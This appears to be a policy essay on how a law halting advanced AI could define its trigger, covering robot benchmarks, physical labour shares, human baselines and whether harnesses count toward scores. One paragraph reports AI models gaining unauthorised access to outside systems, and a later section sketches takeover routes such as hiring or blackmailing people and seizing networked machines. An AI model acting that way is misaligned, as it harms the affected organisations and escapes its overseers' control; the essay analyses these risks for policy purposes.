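The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the most widely quoted recent figure, which is that robots succeed in 12% of "real household tasks". The report gives AI agents a score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, which is within six points of human performance.

The word "real" is misleading. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the household figure to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. The BEHAVIOR competition takes place in a simulator, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report by one of its entrants. eWeek contrasts the result with 89.4% on RLBench, which is also a simulation but has more controlled tasks. The gap between the two figures probably reflects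 how long and complicated the household activities are. Because both benchmarks are simulated, it can't show how much worse robots do in homes than in laboratories.

The 2026 competition has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. An attempt fully succeeds only if it meets every goal condition within 1.5 times the average duration of the human demonstrations. People made 200 demonstrations of each activity by remotely operating the same model of robot that the AI systems control. The robot's body must therefore be capable of the activities, and AI systems that fail at them lack the necessary control, perception or knowledge.

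Results also depend on whether the scoring includes partial credit. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, π0.5 completed 13.5% of complex tasks but scored 0.44 out of 1 for the intermediate steps it reached. The completion rate would matter more to someone who needs the finished result, such as a customer who ordered a cooked meal.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show, and some of the weak results have improved quickly. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs in simulation before and after a round of improvement, using arrangements of objects reserved for testing.

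| Task | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59.1 | 100.0 |
| Stack bowls | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| Fasten screws | 9.1 | 81.8 |
| Fold clothes | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Insert a key | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Pack objects into a box | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Simulated results may not carry over to real machines. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which presents results from more than 700 real trials on each of three tasks, describes trials on real hardware as the gold standard because simulators still get some of the physics and appearance wrong. It reports that general-purpose robots still struggle in ordinary surroundings, where the camera angle, table height and wording of the instruction vary.

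Commercial use follows a similar pattern. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that companies had deployed robots for navigation, including food delivery in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks. In *Toward Embodied AGI*, Wang and Sun (2025) placed the field between the first and second of five levels, which range from helping with a few elementary tasks to doing open-ended work independently.

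System X's 5% is a win rate against professionals such as cleaners and electricians, so these success rates are not directly comparable to it. Still, a robot that finishes an eighth of a set of household activities would lose most comparisons with anyone who does housework for a living.

### How much human work is physical

Whether to include physical work matters more if it is a large share of all work. There is no agreed way to calculate that share, but the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman made a related estimate in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), using O*NET's survey data on each American occupation. They classified an occupation as one that people cannot do entirely from home if, for instance, its workers had to be outdoors every day or operating vehicles or equipment was very important to it.

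With Lᵢ workers in occupation i, an average wage of wᵢ, and hᵢ equal to 1 if people can do the job from home and 0 if not, the share of wages that goes to on-site work is

P = 1 − (Σ wᵢLᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢLᵢ)

Leaving out wᵢ gives the share of jobs instead. Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The other 63% of jobs, which required at least some on-site work, paid less on average and made up 54% of wages.

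These figures probably overstate the share that is mainly physical. A receptionist may have to be on site without doing much physical work. The method also treats each occupation as a whole, so all of a surgeon's pay counts as on-site, including pay for hours spent reading scans. Estimating the physical share of each task separately would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how much of an operation is physical.

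### The case for leaving it out

Software can do great harm without a body. METR lists attacks on computer systems, manipulation of public opinion and expert guidance for people who want to make biological weapons. The first of these has precedents from 2026, none of which involved a robot. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's models reached four public services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake connected it to the internet. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, though, and a biological attack would still need somebody to do the laboratory work.

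A trigger could cover such systems with a separate test. The Ban Act's second test, on disempowering humanity, doesn't mention a body in the summary by Sanders and Casar, so Congress could count physical work in the domain test and still ban a system that was dangerous through software alone. But relying on the second test is risky, because nobody can safely run a trial to find out whether a system could overthrow a government, whereas an examiner can measure how well it does at programming or law.

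Supporters of the exclusion also worry that counting physical work would trigger a halt too late. METR expects that AGI could lead to robots capable of nearly all physical tasks, especially if AI systems automate robotics research. If so, AI systems would surpass human researchers before they surpassed human plumbers, and a trigger that required both would come after the research that the halt was supposed to prevent. A developer could also stay under the cut-off by never connecting its system to a robot.

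### Dependence on human labour

Critics of the exclusion can answer that a system without robots is less dangerous, so some delay is acceptable. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the chips in them come from factories that people run and repair. Until a system can replace those people, it would soon stop working if it killed them, and they could stop it by refusing to work.

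The best reply is that a system can hire people to do physical work. Electricians already take jobs from clients they never meet, and a system with money could book one by email. *Keep the Future Human* imagines an AGI running a criminal gang that hacks and blackmails thousands of victims and coordinates its staff, "if there is any staff". System X, which beats the median professional in 75% of comparisons in persuasion and sales, might recruit well. A system could also take over machines already connected to a network. METR includes physical systems among the possible targets of automated cyber attacks.

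These substitutes have limits. Hired workers can quit or go to the police, and keeping a chip factory open would require thousands of them to cooperate for years. Remote-controlled machines break down and need people to repair them. Dependence on human labour is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a present-day system could survive for long against human opposition. It protects much less against harm that takes a few days, and less still if robots improve as quickly as the bowl-stacking result suggests they might.

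Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgment, and that it influences which kinds of AI people build. This is a fair criticism of a definition that claims to describe human intelligence in general. It is weaker against a halt trigger, because a legislature can leave nursing out of a danger test without implying that nurses matter less than lawyers.

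For a trigger, it seems most defensible to leave out motor control but keep the knowledge and perception that physical jobs require. A system without motor control could still get a substation rewired if it could find an electrician and tell them exactly how to do it.

### System X with physical work

Adding physical work as a single domain lowers System X's result from 67% to 60%. System X still beats the median professional in most domains, so the Ban Act's wording of 23 September would cover it. A cut-off of at least two thirds would cover it only if the examiner left physical work out. The result would fall further if the list divided physical work into several domains, such as construction, cooking and repair, and System X lost them all.

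| Physical domains on the list | Domains won | More than half? | At least two thirds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 of 9 (67%) | yes | yes |
| 1 | 6 of 10 (60%) | yes | no |
| 2 | 6 of 11 (55%) | yes | no |
| 3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | no | no |

More generally, let p be the physical share of the list and v the share of the non-physical part that a system wins. If it loses all the physical part, its total is

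(1 − p) × v

System X has v = 2/3, so its total stays above one half only while p is below a quarter. If the examiner set p at 54%, the on-site share of wages, the total would be about 31%. Even a system that won every non-physical domain would reach only 46%, so it would not be better than humans across most of the list until it could also do physical work.

Replacing the physical domain with one for directing physical work could reverse the result. If System X guided a tradesperson better than the median supervisor does, it would win 7 of 10 domains and meet the two-thirds cut-off again, without doing any physical work itself.

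## Choosing which humans the system must beat

All of System X's win rates come from comparisons with a median professional. It would probably win in more domains against an average adult, and it would win in fewer against the best specialists alive. The Ban Act's published descriptions mention only "human cognitive performance", which could refer to the performance of any of these groups.

Keep the Future Human rejects a single human level, because people differ so much in how well they do any given kind of cognitive work. An examiner therefore has to choose a point on a scale from an ordinary adult to an organised group of experts.

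### From the median adult to the top percentile

Burnell and colleagues propose a low baseline. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they exclude people with less schooling because real-world work uses knowledge that people usually acquire through education. In each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

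In their 2023 paper on levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues define each level above the lowest by a percentile of adults who already have the relevant skill. For English writing, they would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
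| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than all humans |

The choice of population can matter as much as the percentile. Most adults can't program, so a system at the 50th percentile of a general sample might not be able to write a working program, while one at the 50th percentile of skilled adults would have to match a median programmer. The two baselines are close together for reading a newspaper, because nearly every adult can do it. The skilled baseline also depends on who counts as skilled. If only people who do the work for a living count, the Competent level is roughly System X's baseline, the median professional.

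A system that wins 95% of comparisons with a median mathematician may be well below the 95th percentile of mathematicians. If the system and the mathematician both performed very consistently, the system would win nearly every comparison even if it were only slightly better.

Percentiles also apply to one domain at a time, while people differ in what they are good at. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample across the entire cognitive space. But suppose that people's abilities in the ten faculties were unrelated. The share of people who would beat the system in at least one of them would be

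1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If human abilities in ten domains were independent, 99.9% of people (1 − 0.5¹⁰) would be better in at least one of them than a system at the 50th percentile in all ten. The true share is lower because people who are good in one domain tend to be good in others. Even so, a system can be at the human median in every domain while most people are better than it in at least one.

Other definitions compare AI with experts, which is a much higher standard. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a UK government planning document, includes a trajectory in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all such tasks. *Keep the Future Human* defines "full" AGI similarly and points out that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, which only a large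 group of top experts would have collectively.

### Two ways to beat every human

The strictest comparison with individual humans requires a system to be better than every person. This requirement has two possible meanings when combined with "most domains".

Let s_d be the system's score in domain d, let x_pd be the score of person p in that domain, and let n be the number of domains. The best-specialist test compares the system with the highest human score in each domain:

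s_d > max_p x_pd, for more than n/2 of the domains d

The single-person test compares it with one person at a time:

for every person p: s_d > x_pd, for more than n/2 of the domains d

Any system that passes the best-specialist test also passes the single-person test. A system that outscores the best human in a domain outscores every human in that domain. So if it beats the best specialists in more than n/2 domains, it also beats any particular person in at least those domains.

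The reverse is false, as an example with three people and three domains shows.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domains the system wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Best specialist in each domain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

The system beats each person in two of the three domains, so it passes the single-person test. It fails the best-specialist test in every domain, because a different person scores 9 in each one. The results differ because the system can pass the single-person test by beating different people in different domains, but it must beat everyone in the same domains to pass the best-specialist test.

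How much the tests differ depends on how specialised people are. If one person were the best in every domain, the tests would always agree. On a list of nine domains, a system could come second to a specialist in every one and still pass the single-person test, as long as no one person beat it in more than four. A finer list tends to make the tests differ more. For example, splitting a combined law and finance domain would replace its best all-rounder with the best lawyer and the best financier, each of whom would lead in a smaller share of the list.

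### "All humans on essentially all cognitive tasks"

The Future of Life Institute's phrase "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that there are essentially no tasks on which any human does better than the system, or that the system outperforms each human on essentially all tasks, with exceptions that may differ from person to person.

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and "essentially all" means at least 95%. A hundred specialists each beat the system on ten tasks, with no overlap. Against any one specialist, the system wins 990 tasks, or 99%, so it meets the definition if it is compared with one person at a time. But if it must beat every specialist on a task for that task to count, it wins none, because each task has a specialist who beats it.

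The two readings would be equivalent if the phrase were "all humans on all cognitive tasks". They differ only because "essentially" allows exceptions and leaves unclear whether they must be the same for everyone. The AI Futures Project's "virtually" has the same effect. Putting a figure on "virtually" would not by itself remove this ambiguity, though one reader of the project's forecasts objected that the definition was useless until somebody did so.

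Morris and colleagues avoid it by first defining superhuman performance on a single task, as outperforming 100% of humans, and then considering how many tasks the system performs at that level. This is the best-specialist test. It also seems the more natural reading of the Future of Life Institute's phrase, since people usually compare performance task by task, but a defendant facing prison would have good reason to dispute that reading. Paraphrases can drop the reference to all humans. For example, the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that substantially exceeds "human cognitive performance across essentially every domain".

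### Organised groups of experts

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts, not just any individual, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

One proposed test compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for 10 years, using the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, of 2010. The ASI would have to reliably outperform such groups in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the system would have to do better within about a year.

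Any human baseline tends to rise over time because people become more capable as their technology improves. The limit to 2010 prevents this. A group with no limit on its technology could even build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever beat the group. A legislature could fix a date in the same way for individual professionals. The baseline could also fall if people lose skills by over-relying on AI tools, a risk that Morris and colleagues list. A yearly comparison with people working without AI might then make the same system look better each year.

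Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that does about as well alone as with a large group of humans. They rejected this partly because the bar might be far higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also worried that readers would infer that humans had become obsolete, although people would still have to direct the system towards results they want.

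A group isn't always better than its best member. A thousand club chess players would probably lose to the world champion. Genewein and colleagues therefore count the best that a large group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through one individual or a team of the ideal size. Call this result g_d. Since a team of one is allowed,

g_d ≥ max_p x_pd

A system that beats expert groups in most domains therefore passes the best-specialist test as well, and hence the single-person test.

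As a halt trigger, the group standard has serious problems. Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts for 10 years to test software. An examiner could instead search the historical record for problems that a whole research field had tried and failed to solve. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is perhaps an example from one narrow area. Morris and colleagues judge it better at this task than the world's top scientists. But sales and nursing don't have lists of famous unsolved problems. A halt would also come very late, after somebody had built a system that could do a research field's decade of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, although it falls below their bar.

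### Matching the humans to the worry

If the worry is that AI will replace workers, the median professional is a sensible baseline, because employers compare the system with people they could realistically hire. "Most domains" fits this worry less well, because a translator can lose her job to a system that can only translate. Breadth matters more for whether she can find other work, since a system that beats the median professional in most domains also competes for most of the other jobs she might take. Morris and colleagues expect job displacement to become a likely risk at their Expert level, the 90th percentile.

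The single-person test suits the worry that AI could outdo any individual. A fraudster's target or a lone negotiator may have to deal with a system without help, and a system that is better than that person at most things has a large advantage. But the system may not need to be better at most things, since a fraud can succeed by exploiting one weakness. People who realise they are outmatched can also often get help from a lawyer or a friend.

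Institutions routinely combine specialists. If Ana, Ben and Chloe from the table form a company and each handle their own specialty, the company scores 9 in every domain and beats the system in all three, although the system beats each of them in two. The single-person test is therefore weak evidence of whether a system could overpower a government or a large company. The best-specialist test is better evidence, and the expert-group test is better still, because an institution can also put many people on one problem. The full essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns of this larger danger, saying that superintelligent systems could supplant "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

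If a halt is meant to prevent loss of control, the 99th percentile of professionals seems a better baseline for triggering it than the best specialist. That percentile is close to the best a rich institution can hire in most fields, and an examiner can measure it. Few institutions employ the best person in the world at anything, let alone at everything. Morris and colleagues think concerns about extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, and their example is a system that outperforms its human operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them. Those operators are a particular group of engineers and managers, some of whom may know little about law or persuasion.

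### System X against other people

Suppose that System X beats the best specialist only in mathematics and in software and security. Its result falls from 6 of 9 domains to 2 of 9, or 22%, so it no longer beats humans in most domains.

The single-person test is harder to work out, because results against median professionals don't show which talents occur together in one person. System X beats everyone in two domains, so it must beat each person in three more to reach five out of nine. Hardly anyone could prevent this, because it would require matching or beating System X in at least five of the other seven. A brilliant novelist may be better at writing but is unlikely to be better at scientific research and finance as well. A top lawyer who now runs a large company might be better at law and finance, writing, persuasion, managing people and running long projects, and System X fails the test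 if even one such person exists.

| Humans compared | Domains System X wins | Most domains? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median adult | 6 to 9 | yes |
| Median professional | 6 | yes |
| 99th percentile of professionals | 2 to 6 | unknown |
| Every individual, one at a time | at least 2 against each person | probably not |
| Best specialist in each domain | 2 | no |
| Large groups of experts | 0 to 2 | no |

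The range for the median adult assumes that an ordinary adult is no better than a professional at the professional's own work. The "probably not" depends on a few extraordinarily versatile people, which is a strange basis for a law. If the system had to beat 99% of individuals in most domains, instead of every individual, those few people could no longer make it fail, and System X might pass.

### How good human baselines are

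All of these tests need measurements of real people, and the available measurements are often limited. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a rigorous human comparison as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim about a system's capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and AI tests and, if they have no human baseline, to justify whatever they use instead.

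Three recent studies show how much the human comparison group can vary. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests the cognitive abilities of language models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected human answers through the recruitment site Prolific, and *MANBench* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether a model that handles images and text is smarter than a human.

| Study | People | Who they were | Pay |
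| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AwarenessBench* | 36 | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students, 12 IT engineers | $70 for up to about five hours |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | 420 after exclusions | fact checkers from a pool experienced in testing AI | £15 an hour |
| *MANBench* | 575 | mostly volunteers found through social media and personal networks | $2 for about 20 minutes |

None of these groups is a sample of median professionals in law or management, and few leading lawyers would work for £15 an hour. The fact checkers answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each. They could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, whereas *AwarenessBench* barred such tools. Beating one of these groups is therefore not equivalent to beating another.

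People may also do worse than they could if nothing depends on their answers. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a pilot study of 100 people, who received no reward for correct answers, with a second pilot that offered one. Average accuracy was higher with the reward in 19 of 27 comparisons. If rewards made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 3% chance of accuracy being higher with the reward in 19 or more. The comparisons weren't fully independent, and in two thirds of them people were working with a chatbot, so this is modest evidence that not rewarding correct answers lowers a human baseline. *ChatBench* describes the improvement as small.

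*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) has a more careful baseline than most. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and exactly ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes, a, compared with the human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)²

If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1%. A system more efficient than the human can score slightly above 100%, up to a cap.

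To set the baseline h, the designers rank the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and take the upper-median finisher, such as the third out of four or five. This prevents one exceptional player from setting the standard, but it ignores everyone who failed to finish. If four of the ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the third-best of the ten, whereas if all ten complete it, the baseline is the sixth-best. The system therefore must beat a relatively stronger human on harder levels.

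The designers also describe every game as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two of the ten testers solved it independently. An average tester could in principle have solved as few as 20% of the games, although six or more people solved many of them. The 100% figure describes what the testers achieved as a group, much like the company that Ana, Ben and Chloe formed.

A baseline of this kind can make "superhuman" sound more impressive than it is. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports "super-human action efficiency" for an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the benchmark's public games. In that run, the agent matched or beat the human baseline on about 94 levels, which is 66% of those it cleared and 52% of the total. The humans were typical successful players from small groups of volunteers, and the public games are easier than the private ones.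 The agent's efficiency is impressive, but it doesn't show that the agent plays better than the best humans.

Estimating the best human score is much harder than estimating a typical one. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the human sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. One difficulty is that the maximum depends on how many people are tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 people will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. A developer who wanted its system to pass, or a campaigner who wanted it to pass so as to trigger a halt, could get that result by testing fewer people.

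The chance that a random sample of n people includes anyone from the top fraction q is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A random sample of 12 people has an 11% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people. For the top 0.01%, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 people, and that threshold is still some way below the best person in a large profession.

An examiner can sometimes invite the best performers in a domain instead of sampling. This works in chess, where ratings identify the best players, and would partly work in competition mathematics. But people who manage hospital wards have no comparable ranking, so a trigger based on beating the best specialists would rely on measurement in some domains and guesswork in others.

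The 99th percentile is easier to estimate. Among 1,000 randomly chosen professionals in a domain, about ten would score above it, enough that the estimate wouldn't depend on a single outstanding person. System X's nine domains would require 9,000 people. Paying each of them $1,000 for one day's work would cost $9 million.

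## Deciding whether tools and scaffolding count

The examiner also has to decide whether to count added software as part of the AI system. System X's win rates so far are for the model alone. Suppose it wins only 20% of comparisons in running long projects, mainly because it keeps no memory between sessions. A programmer could give it a file where it can save notes and read them later. If System X then ran projects better than the median professional, one examiner might conclude that the weakness was gone, and another that the file was only hiding it.

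### Workarounds for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues would side with the second examiner. They use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds that use a system's strengths to make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Some windows can hold an entire codebase, so developers fill them with everything the model needs to remember, using its good working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

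Hendrycks and colleagues' other example is document search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model then invents fewer facts, but they think the search hides two faults: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it keeps no growing record of its own experience.

The objection about days and weeks has weakened somewhat since 2025. NVIDIA reports that its coding agent AVO spent seven days speeding up one component of AI software. AVO tried more than 500 approaches and kept its results and reasoning in a memory outside the context window, and a supervising program redirected it when progress stalled. But AVO could measure the speed of each version it wrote, whereas a manager gets much vaguer feedback on a project that lasts months.

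It is also hard to distinguish a workaround from a real ability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that genuine long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters. That module would also be an addition to the model, but the system would learn from its experience instead of rereading a record of it.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, accepts the criticism of contortions but thinks some aids extend an ability the system already has. To tell these aids from contortions, he proposes testing the system with its full scaffolding, with part of it disabled, and with none. In his hypothetical example, two systems score equally well at retrieving information until the examiner interferes with their aids.

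| System | Full scaffolding (%) | Degraded (%) | None (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, which keeps facts in a long context | 80 | 45 | 20 |
| B, which searches documents | 80 | 70 | 65 |

Reynolds classifies System B's search tool as compensation because the system gets worse gradually. He classifies System A's long context as a contortion because the score collapses without it. As a rule of thumb, an aid is compensation if each step lowers the score by less than 20 percentage points, and a contortion if the first step lowers it by more than 30 or the second causes a near-total collapse. Some aids fall between these limits.

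Reynolds also checks whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. He correlates its domain scores from before each change with those from after it, and converts the average correlation r into an index, (1 + r) / 2. A compensatory aid should leave the index above 0.7. This requirement is lenient, since an average correlation just over 0.4 meets it.

A 1998 philosophical argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers helps explain the disagreement. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind, as long as he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads.

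Otto would fail Reynolds's test because he couldn't find the museum without the notebook. But anyone would fail if an examiner switched off the part of their brain that stores addresses. Clark and Chalmers's conditions instead concern how reliably the aid is available to its user. On their view, a memory file that System X loads in every session could be part of the system, while a website it searches occasionally probably would not be.

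### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate easily. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. Tests of people also measure the whole brain, even though it has specialised parts.

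Counting tools as part of an AI system has the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a history test no longer measures its memory. A minimum safeguard is to give the people in the human baseline the same tools.

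For System X, this safeguard supports counting the memory file, since professionals who run long projects keep notes too. It cannot extend to giving people the AI system itself, because a professional with a copy of System X could hand in its work and would rarely lose to it.

Another problem with testing the model alone is that abilities move from the scaffolding into the model. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A rule that ignored scaffolding would have excluded step-by-step reasoning until o1 and counted it from then on.

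### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it under two harnesses on its ARC-AGI-3 games. These games are scored by comparing a system's number of moves with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both on the semi-private games, which the foundation withholds from the public.

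The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but must select what to write in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, condenses a long conversation to fit in the context window.

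The two best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
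| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

OpenAI had identified the likely reason two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which described tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games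 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The harness that preserves reasoning seems closer to the human testers' conditions. They had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their reasons for each move. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness where the model could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats that performance as the combined work of the model and its tools, because the testers had no such help.

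ARC Prize and OpenAI drew different conclusions from the main result. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and prefers that harness for comparing companies. It treats the Provider Adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize described this as surpassing human parity in action efficiency but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks.

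OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for Sol. A footnote explains that OpenAI changed two settings to match ordinary use and that neither specifically targets the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. Astra scored far higher than Sol on either comparison.

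If a halt trigger had a domain for learning unfamiliar games, whether Astra won it could depend on the harness. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, well short of the human baseline, and 99.9% with the other, essentially matching it. With a less demanding human standard, the harness might not matter. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played, so Astra would probably beat the average tester with either harness.

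### How much scaffolding adds elsewhere

Researchers knew about gains of this kind well before Astra. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed "post-training enhancements", such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser or letting it choose the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

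Newer results range from large gains to none. *ARC-AGI-3* describes harnesses that researchers built while looking at only three public games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The benchmark's designers concluded that scores obtained with a specially engineered harness don't measure progress towards AGI, and initially kept such harnesses off their official leaderboard.

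NVIDIA's result is harder to dismiss as preparation for one test, because NVIDIA had already used its agent, AVO, to speed up software. It connected AVO to ARC-AGI-3 and ran it with Claude Opus 5, and the system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for the same model. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed. The result covers only the public games, and NVIDIA borrowed parts of the game interface from an earlier harness built for ARC-AGI-3.

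More scaffolding doesn't always help. In a competition that ARC Prize (2026) ran on the same benchmark, one winning entry got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

AI systems can also write scaffolding for themselves. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) gave models a general coding tool and asked them to build, without human help, a program for playing ARC-AGI-3. Each model could revise its program twice after seeing how the program did on five games. The researchers then tested every version on twenty other games.

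The 27 programs scored from zero to near the maximum. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the twenty games the models hadn't practised on. Two revisions added 8.4 points on the practice games but only 2.8 (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the others. Fifteen programs improved on the unpractised games and twelve got worse. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clearer benefits on the same benchmark from revising the harness automatically. Some runs revised only its memory, while others also revised its tools and skills. Together, these studies suggest that a model can sometimes build excellent scaffolding for itself, but not reliably.

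### What the test is for

Whether to count an aid depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to understand intelligence has good reason to discount some scaffolding. If an engineer studies a set of games and writes winning strategies into the harness, a high score partly reflects the engineer's skill. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know which human abilities a system has, and answers it finds with a search engine don't show whether it has a memory.

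A halt trigger exists to prevent harm, which depends on what the whole system can do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, and the harm was the same even if a single model working alone might have failed. Scaffolding that took human ingenuity to design should count too, because anyone can copy the software once an engineer has written it. Decisions that a person makes while the system runs should not count, because the examiner would then be testing a team of human and AI.

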